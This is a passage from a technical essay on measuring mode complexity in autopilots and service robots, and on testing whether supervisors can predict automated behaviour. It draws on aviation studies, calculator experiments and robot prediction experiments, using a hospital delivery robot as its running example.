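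Two of the reasons for this growth apply to robots too. The 757 belonged to the first generation of large airliners that two people could fly instead of three, so manufacturers automated more of the work. Better navigation also let an aircraft work out its own position throughout the flight, where older autopilots had followed one radio beacon at a time. Once the automation could sense more, designers could make it change mode at a chosen place, height or speed. Robots will probably gain modes in the same way when a hospital wants one person to oversee ten of them or a maker adds a better sensor.

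*Solving the Brittleness Problem* (Mohrmann, 2026) describes a still growing number of interacting aircraft systems, such as fault management systems that automatically call up the right checklist.

The displays a crew can see are a poor guide to growth in the number of modes. The number of separate cockpit displays peaked in about the early 1970s and then fell, as screens with several pages replaced single instruments. Similarly, a robot's supervisor may see one tidy map on one screen, however many modes the robot has.

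A mode count also doesn't show how the modes connect. Two robots with four modes each can differ greatly in how many combinations of sensor readings make them change mode. Measuring that difference requires counting conditions and branches.

### Counting the paths

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a program. Thomas McCabe proposed the measure in 1976, and programmers use it to plan tests. *Structured Testing* (Watson and McCabe, 1996), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, presents a testing method based on it.

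To calculate it, one draws the program as points joined by arrows. Paths are independent if none of them is just a combination of the others, which in practice means that each new path takes at least one arrow that the earlier paths did not. For a drawing with e arrows, n points and t end points, the number is

V = e − n + t + 1

Vakil and Hansman applied this to single mode transitions. They represented the starting mode, each condition and each possible end as points. From each condition, one arrow leads onward if the condition is true, and another leads back to the starting mode if it is false.

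The simplest case is a button that switches the autopilot from one mode to another. The drawing has three points (the starting mode, the condition "button pressed" and the end mode) and three arrows, so V = 3 − 3 + 1 + 1 = 2. The two paths are changing mode and staying in the starting mode.

A second condition joined by AND raises the score by one, to 3, because it adds one more place where the transition can fail. A second condition joined by OR raises it by two, to 4, because it adds a condition and also a separate route to the end. Counting in this way gives a formula that needs no drawing:

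V = C + B + t

C is the number of conditions. B is the number of extra branches that ORs create, so four alternatives joined by ORs add three branches. The last term, t, is the number of possible ends. A mode with two possible targets counts as two ends, because an aircraft can be in the right mode and still level off at the wrong altitude.

If the same group of conditions appears in several transitions, Vakil and Hansman refine the count by treating the group as a single condition wherever it appears and counting its contents only once. This makes sense because someone who has learned the group doesn't have to learn it again.

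### Altitude capture on the MD-11

Their worked example comes from the MD-11, a three-engined airliner. A pilot who wants to climb or descend can select vertical speed mode and a new altitude. As the aircraft approaches that altitude, the autopilot goes into altitude capture, which eases it into level flight, and then into altitude hold. The five transitions among these modes score as follows:

| Transition | Conditions | Extra branches | Ends | V |
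|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed to a new vertical speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Vertical speed to altitude capture | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Altitude capture back to vertical speed | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Altitude capture to altitude hold | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Altitude hold to vertical speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Most of the complexity is in the step backwards, which has the high score and occurs when something interrupts the capture. For example, if the pilot moves the wheel that sets the vertical speed while the aircraft is levelling off, the autopilot returns to vertical speed mode for a short time. A pilot might make dozens of ordinary climbs without encountering this rule. The normal sequence of climbing, capturing and holding is fairly simple, and so is leaving altitude hold.

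An average over the five transitions would have hidden this. The table is most useful for finding the one transition that needs a closer look. A designer might then simplify that transition, display it better or cover it in training.

### Scoring the delivery robot

The delivery robot's reroute mode can end in three ways. The robot finds another way and goes to deliver, finds that there is no other way and goes to park, or meets a park trigger and goes to park. That makes three conditions, one OR (since two of the conditions lead to park) and two end modes:

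V = 3 + 1 + 2 = 6

The longer method gives the same answer. The drawing has nine arrows, six points and two ends, and 9 − 6 + 2 + 1 = 6.

"Another way found" and "no other way" count as two conditions, although they look like opposites, because both are false while the robot is still driving back to the junction or searching its map.

The same count for the other modes, taking all the exits from each mode together, gives this table:

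| Leaving | Conditions | Extra branches | Ends | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Yield | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Reroute | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Park | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Park scores highest, even though a parked robot does nothing and only one button gets it moving again. Its four conditions are the press of "resume" and the three possible reasons for parking. Its three ends are deliver with the old route, reroute, and deliver with the charging station as the target.

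### The survey of pilots

These scores are worth calculating only if they relate to what people find difficult. Vakil and Hansman tested this with a web survey advertised through industry contacts and pilots' mailing lists. Of the 105 pilots who took part, 93 gave valid responses. They averaged 10,250 flight hours, and all but four flew commercially.

Each pilot in the survey was asked to name the three most difficult mode transitions in their current aircraft and describe how each one worked. Many named only one, so the pilots described 139 in all, about half the possible number. Vertical modes made up 70 percent of those named. The most common answer, from 12 pilots, was the transition from flight level change to altitude capture.

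The pilots also classified each transition, and could choose more than one type. They called 57 percent automatic, 46 percent manual and 28 percent armed. Vakil and Hansman had expected the automatic ones but were surprised by how many were manual. This is some evidence against the idea that uncommanded transitions cause most of the difficulty, although a transition can be both manual and automatic. An aircraft may level off because the pilot presses a button or because it has reached the selected altitude, and having both routes may be why the change is confusing.

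Vakil and Hansman could score 29 of the difficult transitions because they had detailed manuals for the aircraft involved, which were Boeing 737s, 757s and 767s and the Airbus A320. For comparison, they scored 33 typical transitions from the 737-300 and 757 manuals.

| Average per transition | Difficult (29) | Typical (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 3.03 | 2.00 |
| Extra branches | 1.62 | 0.67 |
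| Ends | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| V | 6.45 | 3.91 |

The difference is too large to be easily explained by chance. With 95 percent confidence, the typical transitions scored at least 1.4 lower.

The real difference may be smaller than the table suggests. The study's appendix lists the individual scores, and those for the difficult transitions average only about 5.7. The scores for conditions and ends agree with the summary, but those for branches average about 0.9 instead of 1.62. With the appendix scores, the gap between difficult and typical transitions is about 1.8 points instead of 2.5.

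The comparison has other weaknesses. Several pilots named the same transition, and each report counted separately, so the 29 cases are not all independent. The typical set also left out emergency modes, while some of the difficult transitions involved automatic protection against flying too fast or too slowly. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the many other differences between emergency and routine behaviour, rather than the number of conditions.

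The survey also asked pilots to compare their difficult transitions with two common ones, which score 2 and 5. Most judged the difficult ones more complicated than either, and the difference was greater for the transition that scores 2, which agrees with the formula. But among the difficult transitions, Vakil and Hansman found no relationship between rating and score. Those that pilots rated "much more complicated" than the common ones did not score higher than those rated "equally complicated".

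Vakil and Hansman suspect that this happened because they scored the manual's account of each transition, while pilots rated their own mental models of it. That is plausible, but the narrow range of scores is a simpler explanation and may be enough. All but two of the difficult transitions listed in the appendix score between 4 and 7, which would make a relationship hard to detect.

One individual case is more troubling for the formula. Four A320 pilots named the change from altitude capture back to vertical speed as difficult, though it scores only 4 on that aircraft, about the same as a typical transition. One of its two triggers is turning the altitude knob. A pilot who turns that knob means to change the target altitude and may not expect to change the mode as well. If that is why the pilots found the change difficult, counting conditions would not reveal the problem.

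The survey therefore supports using the score to decide which transitions to examine first. It doesn't justify setting a pass mark, and a low score is not evidence that a transition is easy. Vakil and Hansman say that neither this score nor the number of modes should be the only measure of complexity. They also ask whether people's ability to monitor a system collapses beyond some number of modes, but they could not answer this from their data.

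### How the score can mislead

The delivery robot's score of 6 for reroute depends on treating "park trigger" as one condition. The trigger actually contains four: "park now" pressed, "park at next bay" pressed, bay reached, and battery at 15 percent. If the diagram shows all four, reroute has six conditions, three extra branches and two ends, and scores 11, although the robot hasn't changed. Scores are comparable only if the same person, or at least the same set of rules, determined the level of detail for all of them.

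The score also depends on how the designer words the conditions. A delivering robot yields to "an obstacle within two metres", which is one condition. If the designer writes "a person, a bed or a trolley" instead, there are three conditions joined by ORs, and the score for leaving the deliver mode doubles from 4 to 8. Vakil and Hansman point out that even logically equivalent statements can score differently. "The door is open and the path is clear" means the same as "it is not the case that the door is shut or the path is blocked", but the version with OR scores one point more.

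They counted inconsistently themselves. Their appendix describes one transition, from vertical navigation to altitude hold, in identical words in the difficult and typical sets, but scores it 7 in the difficult set and 9 in the typical set because they counted two extra branches in the typical set. The error works against their conclusion, since correcting either score would widen the gap between the two sets. But if two careful researchers can score the same transition two points apart, a designer should not read much into the difference between a 6 and a 7.

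The score also doesn't measure what the supervisor can see. Park scores 7 because "resume" has three possible results. If the designer redrew park as the three modes it really is, "resume" would score 2 in each. This would help the supervisor a lot if the screen showed three different labels and not at all if it still showed only "park", but the scores would be the same either way. Vakil and Hansman raise the same objection to many measures of complexity, which is one reason they also tried testing people's predictions directly, in a small experiment with calculators.

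The score also doesn't depend on how often a branch occurs. Suppose the robot finds its path clear again 50 times a day, and once a month finds no other way through. Both conditions add one point, although the supervisor will know the first by heart within a week and may have forgotten the second. A designer who has records of the robot's trips can write the frequency beside each arrow. The arrows to worry about are those that are both rare and harmful to misread, like the Predator's lost-link loop, and the score doesn't show whether a design has any.

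### State machines and behaviour trees

A mode transition diagram is close to a finite state machine, a program made of states and the events that move it between them. Many robots run on state machines, but many others run on behaviour trees, which are branching structures of actions and checks that the software repeatedly goes through from the top. According to *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026), a library called BehaviorTree.CPP has become the usual choice for behaviour trees, and the widely used navigation software Nav2 relies on it. Such a tree is stored in a text file that a designer can read. Most state machine packages define the states and transitions in program code, so someone may have to extract the diagram by hand.

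The choice between a state machine and a behaviour tree greatly affects the score. In *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2022) used each to program a simulated robot with an arm to fetch a cube and put it on another table, with the same basic skills. The state machine, which could recover from failures, had a cyclomatic complexity of 14. This rose to 20 when they let the robot recharge at any point in the task, and to 24 when they also made it dock at the end. The behaviour tree scored 1 throughout, because the scoring method they followed gives every behaviour tree a 1.

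Yet the robot did much the same thing whichever program controlled it. Someone watching it would have had the same behaviour to predict, whether the score was 24 or 1. The measure was useful for the purpose that Iovino and colleagues had in mind, which was to compare how hard the programs were to modify. It can't tell a supervisor anything unless both robots are first drawn in the same notation. (Their scores are also for whole programs, so they are not comparable with Vakil and Hansman's scores for single transitions.)

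The recharging step shows how a seemingly small request can require many changes to a state machine. Every existing state needed a new transition to the recharge state. This was a minor change with one cube, but in a version with five cubes and a docking step, recharging added 25 transitions to the existing 90. The tree needed only a small new branch near the top.

Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, argue that this does not make a tree easier for a supervisor to follow. In a state machine, the arrows out of the current state show everything the robot could do next. A behaviour tree starts again from the top on every pass, so an urgent check can interrupt any action and send the robot to a different part of the tree. Iovino and colleagues expect an operator to need more training to follow this, though software that highlights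 the running action would help.

They argue this but did not test it on operators. The argument is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because a state machine that can recharge from any state is just as open to interruption, although its transitions are drawn as arrows. Other researchers whom Iovino and colleagues cite consider trees more readable, because a tree does not store past decisions. The delivery robot's "resume" button illustrates the problem these researchers have in mind.

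A designer whose robot runs on a behaviour tree should therefore still draw a mode transition diagram for the supervisor. Each action that looks different from outside, such as waiting or turning back, becomes a mode, and every check that can interrupt it becomes a condition on an arrow. Some robots make this easier by using a small state machine for the modes, so that people can control the switching between them, and a behaviour tree inside each mode for the detailed work. The state machine already provides most of the diagram, but the designer still has to check whether anything inside a tree changes the robot's behaviour enough that a supervisor needs to know about it.

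## Testing whether people can predict the behaviour

A mode diagram shows where a robot's behaviour is complicated, but not whether a supervisor can predict it. To test that, a designer can show people a situation, ask what the robot will do next, and compare their answers with what the robot, or a simulation of it, actually does. Vakil and Hansman proposed measuring automation this way partly because it works even when nobody has a complete description of the rules.

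The score depends on the display as well as on the person's knowledge. The delivery robot's screen, for example, shows "park" for all three reasons it might have parked. If those reasons were equally common, even someone who knew every rule could predict the effect of "resume" only one time in three from the screen alone. A designer can work out this maximum score before testing anyone, by finding situations that look identical on the screen but lead to different behaviour. If people score close to the maximum, more training won't help and the screen has to change. People who score far below it probably don't know the rules.

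Researchers have not settled on one way to test whether people can predict a system's behaviour. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies of what people believe about AI systems, describes the methods as diverse and the underlying concept as fragmented. Designers therefore have to choose what to ask, and their choice affects what the score means.

### Freezing a simulation

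An older method is to question people in the middle of a task. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), an experimenter stops a simulation at moments the participant can't foresee, blanks the screens and asks about the situation. Some of the questions are about the near future, because Endsley's definition of situation awareness includes anticipating what will happen next. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

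For example, a supervisor might be watching three simulated delivery robots when the screen goes dark. The experimenter asks which mode the second robot was in, why it had stopped and what it would have done in the next 30 seconds. A supervisor who knows the rules can still answer wrongly if they were looking at another robot.

An ordinary prediction test leaves the situation in view and tells the person to think about it, so it measures whether people know the rules and can read the display, but not whether they would have been paying attention. A designer can separate lack of attention from the other problems by asking the same question about the near future with the screen on for half the freezes and off for the rest. If people do well with the screen on and badly with it off, they know the rules but are losing track of the robot. If they do badly in both conditions, they either don't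 know the rules or can't see what they need. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens used eye-tracking to draw a similar distinction among airline pilots.

The freezing method needs a working simulation of the whole job. A prediction test needs only screenshots or short videos, so a designer can run one while the design is still on paper. It probably makes sense to start with the prediction test and save the simulation for rules that people have shown they know.

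### Ratings of confidence and trust

Asking people how well they understand a robot or how much they trust it is even easier, but their answers can be a poor guide to how well they predict its behaviour.

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, moving near pedestrians. The robot sometimes signalled with body movement, lights, text or speech. Each person watched ten videos. After each one, they predicted the robot's next action by choosing from six answers, such as "turn left" or "let the pedestrian go ahead", and rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 7.

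| Signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 14% | About 4.7 |
| Body movement | About 44% | About 4.2 |
| Text | About 88% | Above 5.5 |

People who saw no signal did slightly worse than random guessing among the six answers, yet their confidence was above the middle of the scale. Body movement tripled accuracy but lowered confidence. A designer who collected only confidence ratings would have concluded that the movements did harm. Trust did not differ significantly between the signals, so it was even less informative.

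The participants were watching as passers-by might, and the text nearly told them the answer, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well supervisors at a desk would predict the behaviour. The mismatch between accuracy and confidence is more likely to apply to supervisors too. A supervisor who has never seen the delivery robot follow its low-battery rule has no reason to feel unsure about "resume".

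Converting ratings into predictions afterwards doesn't solve the problem. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their confidence that a robot arm would succeed at household tasks. They counted agreement as a prediction of success and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. By this measure, people who saw the robot's estimated success rate were right 61.9 percent of the time. But the robots succeeded in about 66 percent of attempts on average, so someone who always predicted success would have done about as well.

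Any prediction score needs to be compared with the score from always guessing the most common outcome. Suppose that nine out of ten obstacles in the hospital move within 20 seconds. A supervisor who always expects a yielding robot to continue along its route will be right 90 percent of the time without knowing that reroute mode exists.

### The calculator experiment

Vakil and Hansman tried their measure on two designs of pocket calculator, a device simple enough to test almost completely. On an ordinary four-function calculator, a person adds 3 and 5 by pressing "3 + 5 =". If the person leaves something out, the calculator fills it in. The other design uses reverse Polish notation, in which the same sum is "3 Enter 5 +". It takes longer to learn, but the user has to enter everything in a fixed order, so the calculator has less to fill in.

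The participants were 22 graduate students in science and engineering, 11 for each design. Each student predicted the results of about 80 sequences of four keystrokes without a calculator. The sequences covered every pattern that a reduced set of keys allowed, including nonsense such as "= = = 8". Vakil and Hansman included the nonsense to test rare and abnormal situations along with familiar ones.

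Students predicted 89.8 percent of results correctly for reverse Polish notation and 80.7 percent for the four-function design. The difference was statistically significant at the 95 percent level, even with 11 people in each group.

The mistakes clustered. Most sequences gave little trouble, while a few defeated nearly everyone. These examples come from the sequences that Vakil and Hansman discuss:

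| Design | Keys | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-function | 3 0 + = | 30 | The missing second number counts as 0 |
| Four-function | 9 × − = | 9 | The minus replaces the times, and the missing number counts as 0 |
| Four-function | 4 × = = | 64 | The result of multiplying by 4 twice |
| Reverse Polish | 6 Enter − Enter | 6 | The minus causes an error, which the next key clears |

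The third example shows why it is so hard to predict how a calculator fills in missing inputs. A student who had worked out from the first two that a missing number counts as zero would wrongly expect 4 × 0. On the reverse Polish calculators, students made more mistakes about what happened after an error than about anything else. They often did not know whether the calculator would keep the numbers they had already entered.

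Vakil and Hansman's diagrams showed four modes for each calculator, so the number of modes did not explain the gap. The reverse Polish calculator mostly moves through its modes in one order, while the four-function calculator has extra transitions for missing numbers and replaced operators.

The gap may also exist because the students used the type of calculator they already knew. People who choose reverse Polish notation have had to learn an unusual system, and may understand their calculators better than most people understand an ordinary one. Vakil and Hansman found no significant difference between the groups' scores in a school mathematics test, which makes a difference in mathematical ability less likely, but the test didn't measure how well the students knew their calculators. A stronger experiment would assign people to a design at random and give both groups the same training.

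The delivery robot has close equivalents of both kinds of mistake. The "Resume" command has a missing input, the destination, which the robot fills in from memory. A supervisor also may not know whether a robot that stops for a fault will keep its delivery or abandon it.

Vakil and Hansman found similar hidden inputs in autopilots. In 1994 an Airbus A310 was approaching Orly airport in Paris when its flaps came down while it was still flying too fast for them. The automation detected the excessive speed, changed mode and raised the nose to climb to the altitude that procedures required the crew to set in case they abandoned the landing. The aircraft stalled, but the crew recovered it.

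### Learning when an AI is wrong

The calculator experiment tested knowledge that people already had. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) instead studied how people learn a system's behaviour from experience, and which features of the system make this harder. Its experiment concerned an AI's mistakes, and participants did not supervise a robot or have to anticipate a change of mode.

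Online workers played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's judgement or press "compute" to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if he was wrong, and computing earned nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting earns on average

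4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

This is positive only when p is above 0.8. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning Marvin's error boundary, the line between the cases he got right and wrong.

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game and removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who were not trying. In the simplest versions, Marvin was wrong whenever an object had a certain combination of features and right otherwise.

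One worker's record shows how a mental model can stay only partly right for a long time. Marvin was wrong about all small circles. The worker first lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those. She kept accepting Marvin's judgement on small blue circles until she lost money on them too, and then learned to override those as well. She began to act as if colour did not matter only after another mistake with a red one. Most of her wrong decisions came in about the first 45 rounds.

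Workers earned less when Marvin's error boundary was more complex, with two separate weaknesses ("red and square, or small and circular") instead of only the first. They also generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. This matters when designing a supervisor's screen, since each extra reading is another thing that might explain what the robot does.

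With the same number of visible features, workers earned more when the error rule named more of them. A longer rule was easier because it confines the errors to a narrower group of objects, such as those that are small, red and square. Part of the gain may come from fewer errors, since a narrower rule can cover fewer objects.

Randomness harmed workers' choices most when it affected both objects that fitted the rule and objects that didn't. In two versions, Marvin was never wrong on objects that didn't fit the rule, but he was wrong on those that did 85 percent of the time in one version and 70 percent in the other. Workers improved over time in both. In another version, he was wrong 85 percent of the time on objects that fitted the rule and 15 percent of the time on the others, and the share of workers making the right choice stayed close to half.

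The payoffs may explain some of that failure. When Marvin was right 85 percent of the time, accepting his judgement earned an average of 20 × 0.85 − 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when he was always right, so workers who gave up and computed everything lost very little. People did not learn a blurred boundary under those payoffs, but they might have been able to.

For a robot designer, the closest parallel is a rule that depends on something the supervisor can't see. If the delivery robot's sensors sometimes fail to detect a thin pole, the robot's behaviour will look random to the supervisor even though its software is not. The game was also easier than a supervisor's job, because workers learned after every choice whether it was right, while a supervisor who intervenes may never find out what the robot would have done.

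Other patterns of error have received less attention. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, points out that little earlier research compared them, although a team's performance depends on how well people can detect errors as well as on the AI's accuracy.

### Predicting a robot's path

Experiments with simulated robots come closer to a supervisor's task, because people predict a sequence of actions. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten small state machines that moved an agent around a grid. People watched 20 steps of an agent's movement and then predicted its next five actions.

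Some of the ten programs would be hard to tell apart from 20 steps. Two of them patrol the edge of the grid clockwise, but one leaves the edge to avoid coloured blocks, so the two could look the same on an edge with no blocks. Several programs also make the agent immediately drop any block it picks up, and a viewer who never sees it pick one up can't learn that rule. New supervisors who learn by watching a robot have the same difficulty. They will see the common branches many times and the rare ones perhaps not at all, so a test built only from typical footage would miss the gaps in what they know.

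Scoring is less obvious when the answer is a path, because a prediction can be nearly right. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people how two simulated robots behaved, then asked them to predict each robot's path in layouts they had not seen. One robot delivered a package while avoiding mud. The other could pick up a skateboard, which reduced the penalty for each later move. Narayan showed the mud as plain yellow squares to stop people relying on what they already knew about it.

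Narayan scored each answer in two ways. The simpler score was whether the predicted path was one the robot could have chosen as best. The other, called regret, was the difference in total cost between the robot's path and the predicted one, so a small detour counted as a small error. Thirty people took a second test 24 to 36 hours later. On that test, the simpler score did not differ significantly between the two robots, but people predicted the skateboard robot significantly worse as measured by regret.

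The experiment mainly compared three ways of teaching, and its results supported none of its six hypotheses. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant, and only eight to 12 people in each group returned for the second test, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Narayan nevertheless reads the trends as a sign that two of the methods improved memory.

None of these robot experiments tested whether people who predicted better also intervened better. They probably would, since a supervisor who wrongly expects the robot to behave correctly has no reason to intervene. But a prediction score is evidence about only one part of the supervisor's job, so designers should not treat it as a measure of safety.

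### A test for the delivery robot

A designer can build the questions from the mode transition diagram, with at least one scenario for each arrow. Some scenarios should contain an event that changes nothing, such as a bed stopping beside a parked robot, or participants will learn to expect a change every time. The participants should resemble the future supervisors and see the same screen those supervisors will use. If supervisors will usually join a situation after an alert, the scenario should also start after the alert.

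For each scenario, the designer can ask four things:

- What will the robot do next?
- Where will it go?
- Roughly when will it do so?
- Would you step in, and how?

The test needs the question about destination because a person may predict the right mode but the wrong target. Letting people answer in their own words is better than offering a list, since people can learn from a list that includes "turn round and look for another way" that the robot can do this. A confidence rating after each answer is useful because a supervisor who is confidently wrong is less likely to check than one who is unsure.

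The designer should withhold the correct answers until the test is over, because seeing them teaches people the robot's rules. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people took trivia quizzes and estimated how well another player, human or AI, had done on the same questions. Those who saw the real scores after each quiz made most of their adjustments within the first four to six quizzes.

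Kelly and colleagues also found that people expected an AI's ability to vary less between subjects than a person's. Supervisors may likewise assume that a robot they understand well in one mode will be as easy to understand in the others. An average over all modes would hide that mistake, so the designer should report a separate score for each mode, and preferably for each branch.

A test needs far more questions about rare branches than a random sample of real events would provide. A branch that occurs once in 100 events would appear about once in a sample of 100 events from the robot's records, which is too few to measure how well people predict it. But these extra questions make the raw average score unrepresentative of an ordinary day. The designer can correct this by weighting each branch's score by how often the branch occurs, and then by how much harm a wrong prediction would do.

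These invented results show the effect of weighting. The harm scores range from 1 (a minor delay) to 10 (spoiled blood samples).

| Branch | Events per 1,000 | Correct predictions | Harm of an error | Expected harm per 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield to deliver: path clears | 900 | 98% | 1 | 18 |
| Yield to reroute: path stays blocked | 80 | 80% | 2 | 32 |
| Reroute to park: no other way | 10 | 55% | 3 | 13.5 |
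| Park to deliver: "resume" after low battery | 10 | 30% | 10 | 70 |

The last column multiplies the number of events by the share of wrong predictions and the harm score. People's average accuracy is about 95 percent when the four branches are weighted by frequency and about 66 percent when they are weighted equally. But more than half of the expected harm comes from "resume" after a low battery, which makes up only 1 percent of events.

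Vakil and Hansman warn that such weights make the result depend on who chooses them. They suggest basing the weights on existing operating procedures. In a hospital, for instance, the designer could use the hospital's categories for urgent and routine deliveries. The designer should also fix the weights before seeing the results. Otherwise, the designer will be tempted to give the worst branch a low weight.

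Sorting wrong predictions by the action they would lead to also helps. A supervisor who wrongly expects a robot to free itself will leave it stuck, while one who wrongly expects it to stay stuck will interrupt it unnecessarily. Studies of warning systems similarly distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) studied both in a simulated drone task, and note in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that earlier research found the two to have unequal effects.

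### How many answers are enough

A perfect score in a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 60 people each answer one question about "resume" after a low battery, and all of them are right. If the true error rate among supervisors were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be

(1 − p)⁶⁰

If 5 percent of supervisors would get the answer wrong, the chance that all 60 supervisors in a test get it right is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. By the usual 95 percent standard, a perfect result therefore rules out error rates above about 5 percent but can't rule out lower ones.

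If all n answers are correct, the designer can rule out error rates above about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 answers, all correct. A single mistake in 60 answers raises the limit from about 5 percent to nearly 8.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, meaning that one answer doesn't help predict another. This assumption fails when the same person answers repeatedly. Suppose the designer asks six people ten questions each about the low-battery rule, with different corridors and cargoes. Someone who believes that "resume" always continues the delivery will get all ten wrong, and someone who knows the rule will get all ten right, so the last nine answers add almost nothing about that person's belief. In this extreme case, 60 correct answers count as only six, and the true share of supervisors with the wrong belief could be as high as 39 percent.

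Real answers usually fall between these extremes, because people also make slips and some scenarios are harder than others. A common formula estimates how many independent answers a set is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number from each person, and r measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (complete agreement). With 60 answers, ten from each person, and r = 0.3, the effective number of answers is 60/3.7, or about 16. The 3/n approximation then gives a limit of roughly 18 percent instead of 5 percent.

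The same caution applies to the published experiments. The calculator study collected about 880 answers for each design from only 11 people. Cohen and colleagues dealt with the problem by averaging each person's answers before comparing the signals.

For the delivery robot, asking 60 people one question about each of ten branches is more efficient than asking six people 100 questions each. Both plans produce 600 answers, but the first gives 60 independent answers for every branch. The designer should vary the scenario between people so that the result does not depend on one unusually clear video.

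A hospital with only five supervisors can test all of them, so it doesn't have to estimate how many untested supervisors might hold a wrong belief. But those five may forget a rule that rarely applies within months, so the hospital should repeat the test after a delay and after any software update that changes the rules.

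## Comparing the robot's rules with what the supervisor believes

A prediction test finds wrong beliefs only in the situations the designer thought to ask about. Another method can, in principle, cover every situation. The designer writes down what a supervisor probably believes about the robot, in the same form as the robot's own rules, and a computer searches for any sequence of events after which the two don't match. The hard part is working out what the supervisor believes, so it helps to know how people's beliefs about automation usually go wrong.

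### How mental models go wrong

The experienced pilots whom Sarter and Woods tested still had gaps in their knowledge of the Boeing 737's automation. In *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, Javaux (1998) tried to explain why. He collected 44 transition rules for four of the aircraft's vertical modes. The operations manual was incomplete and sometimes wrong, so he also needed the maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and several simulator sessions. He suggested that pilots cope with so many rules by remembering simpler versions, and described two ways this happens.

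In **frequential simplification**, people drop a condition that is nearly always met. For example, pressing the altitude hold switch on the 737 makes the aircraft hold its height, unless it is already following the radio beam down to the runway. Pilots seldom want to level off at that point, so some forget the exception. Javaux describes pilots pressing the switch repeatedly with no effect.

A more dangerous case arises when a pilot abandons a landing. The autopilot climbs away and then levels off at the selected altitude, but only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the climb began and the tail was suitably trimmed. Both conditions usually hold. A pilot who has forgotten them may not check that the aircraft is levelling off, and it could climb through its assigned altitude.

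Javaux distinguishes how often a rule applies from how often each of its conditions is true when the rule applies. People tend to forget a common rule's conditions if they are nearly always true, and may forget a rare rule altogether. For instance, some pilots did not know that the autopilot changes mode by itself if the aircraft can't maintain its speed at the chosen rate of climb.

In **inferential simplification**, people notice a pattern in several rules and apply it to a case that doesn't fit. The pilots in Boeing's research, quoted in AeroSafety World, did this when they assumed that every vertical navigation mode took its altitude from the flight plan. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, give the example of a cordless phone. Pressing its button normally answers a call, but if the phone was in its cradle when it rang, lifting it answers the call and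 pressing the button then cuts the caller off.

Javaux was mostly explaining gaps that people already knew about, and his frequencies came from instructors' impressions, so his theory still needs testing on gaps that nobody has found yet. It is useful to designers anyway, because it suggests what supervisors will believe about a robot before anyone has supervised it. In the hospital, "resume" will usually follow a stop that the supervisor ordered, so supervisors will probably forget that it works differently after a low battery. A supervisor who expected a rerouting robot to pull aside for trolleys would be making an inferential simplification.

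### A formal definition

A designer needs an exact definition of a disagreement to search for one by computer. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, found that earlier writers had left the term "mode confusion" vague. Their own definition compares what the user can observe of the machine with what the user's mental model allows, and leaves out every detail that doesn't matter for safety.

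Let O be the machine's behaviour as the user's senses report it, and E the behaviour that the user expects. There is no mode confusion if

traces(O) ⊆ traces(E) and failures(O) ⊆ failures(E)

A trace is a possible sequence of events. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the machine may refuse to perform next. The first condition means that the machine does nothing the user's model rules out, and the second means that it never refuses to do something the user counts on. Suppose a supervisor expects a yielding robot to drive on as soon as its path clears. The robot breaks the first condition if it turns round instead, and the second if it just stands there.

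The definition requires the user's model to allow everything the machine does, but the model can also allow things the machine never does. A supervisor who knows that the robot will either wait or turn round, but not which, won't be surprised by either. Most other researchers require the two models to match exactly, which Bredereke and Lankenau consider stricter than necessary.

For supervisors, the looser definition arguably misses too much. Someone who believes that the robot might do anything is never confused under it, but can't supervise the robot either. Bredereke and Lankenau treat such ignorance as a separate problem, though they warn that people who have to keep track of many possibilities soon make mistakes. A designer should therefore use the definition to find wrong beliefs and a prediction test to find vague ones.

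They similarly define two situations as different modes only if the machine's later behaviour could differ in a way that matters for safety.

Bredereke and Lankenau also show why surprises are hard to trace. In a small invented example, the user's model lacks one of the machine's modes. The model stops matching the machine at the second input, but the machine does nothing unexpected until the fourth. By then the user has no obvious reason to connect the surprise with its cause.

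### The Rolland wheelchair

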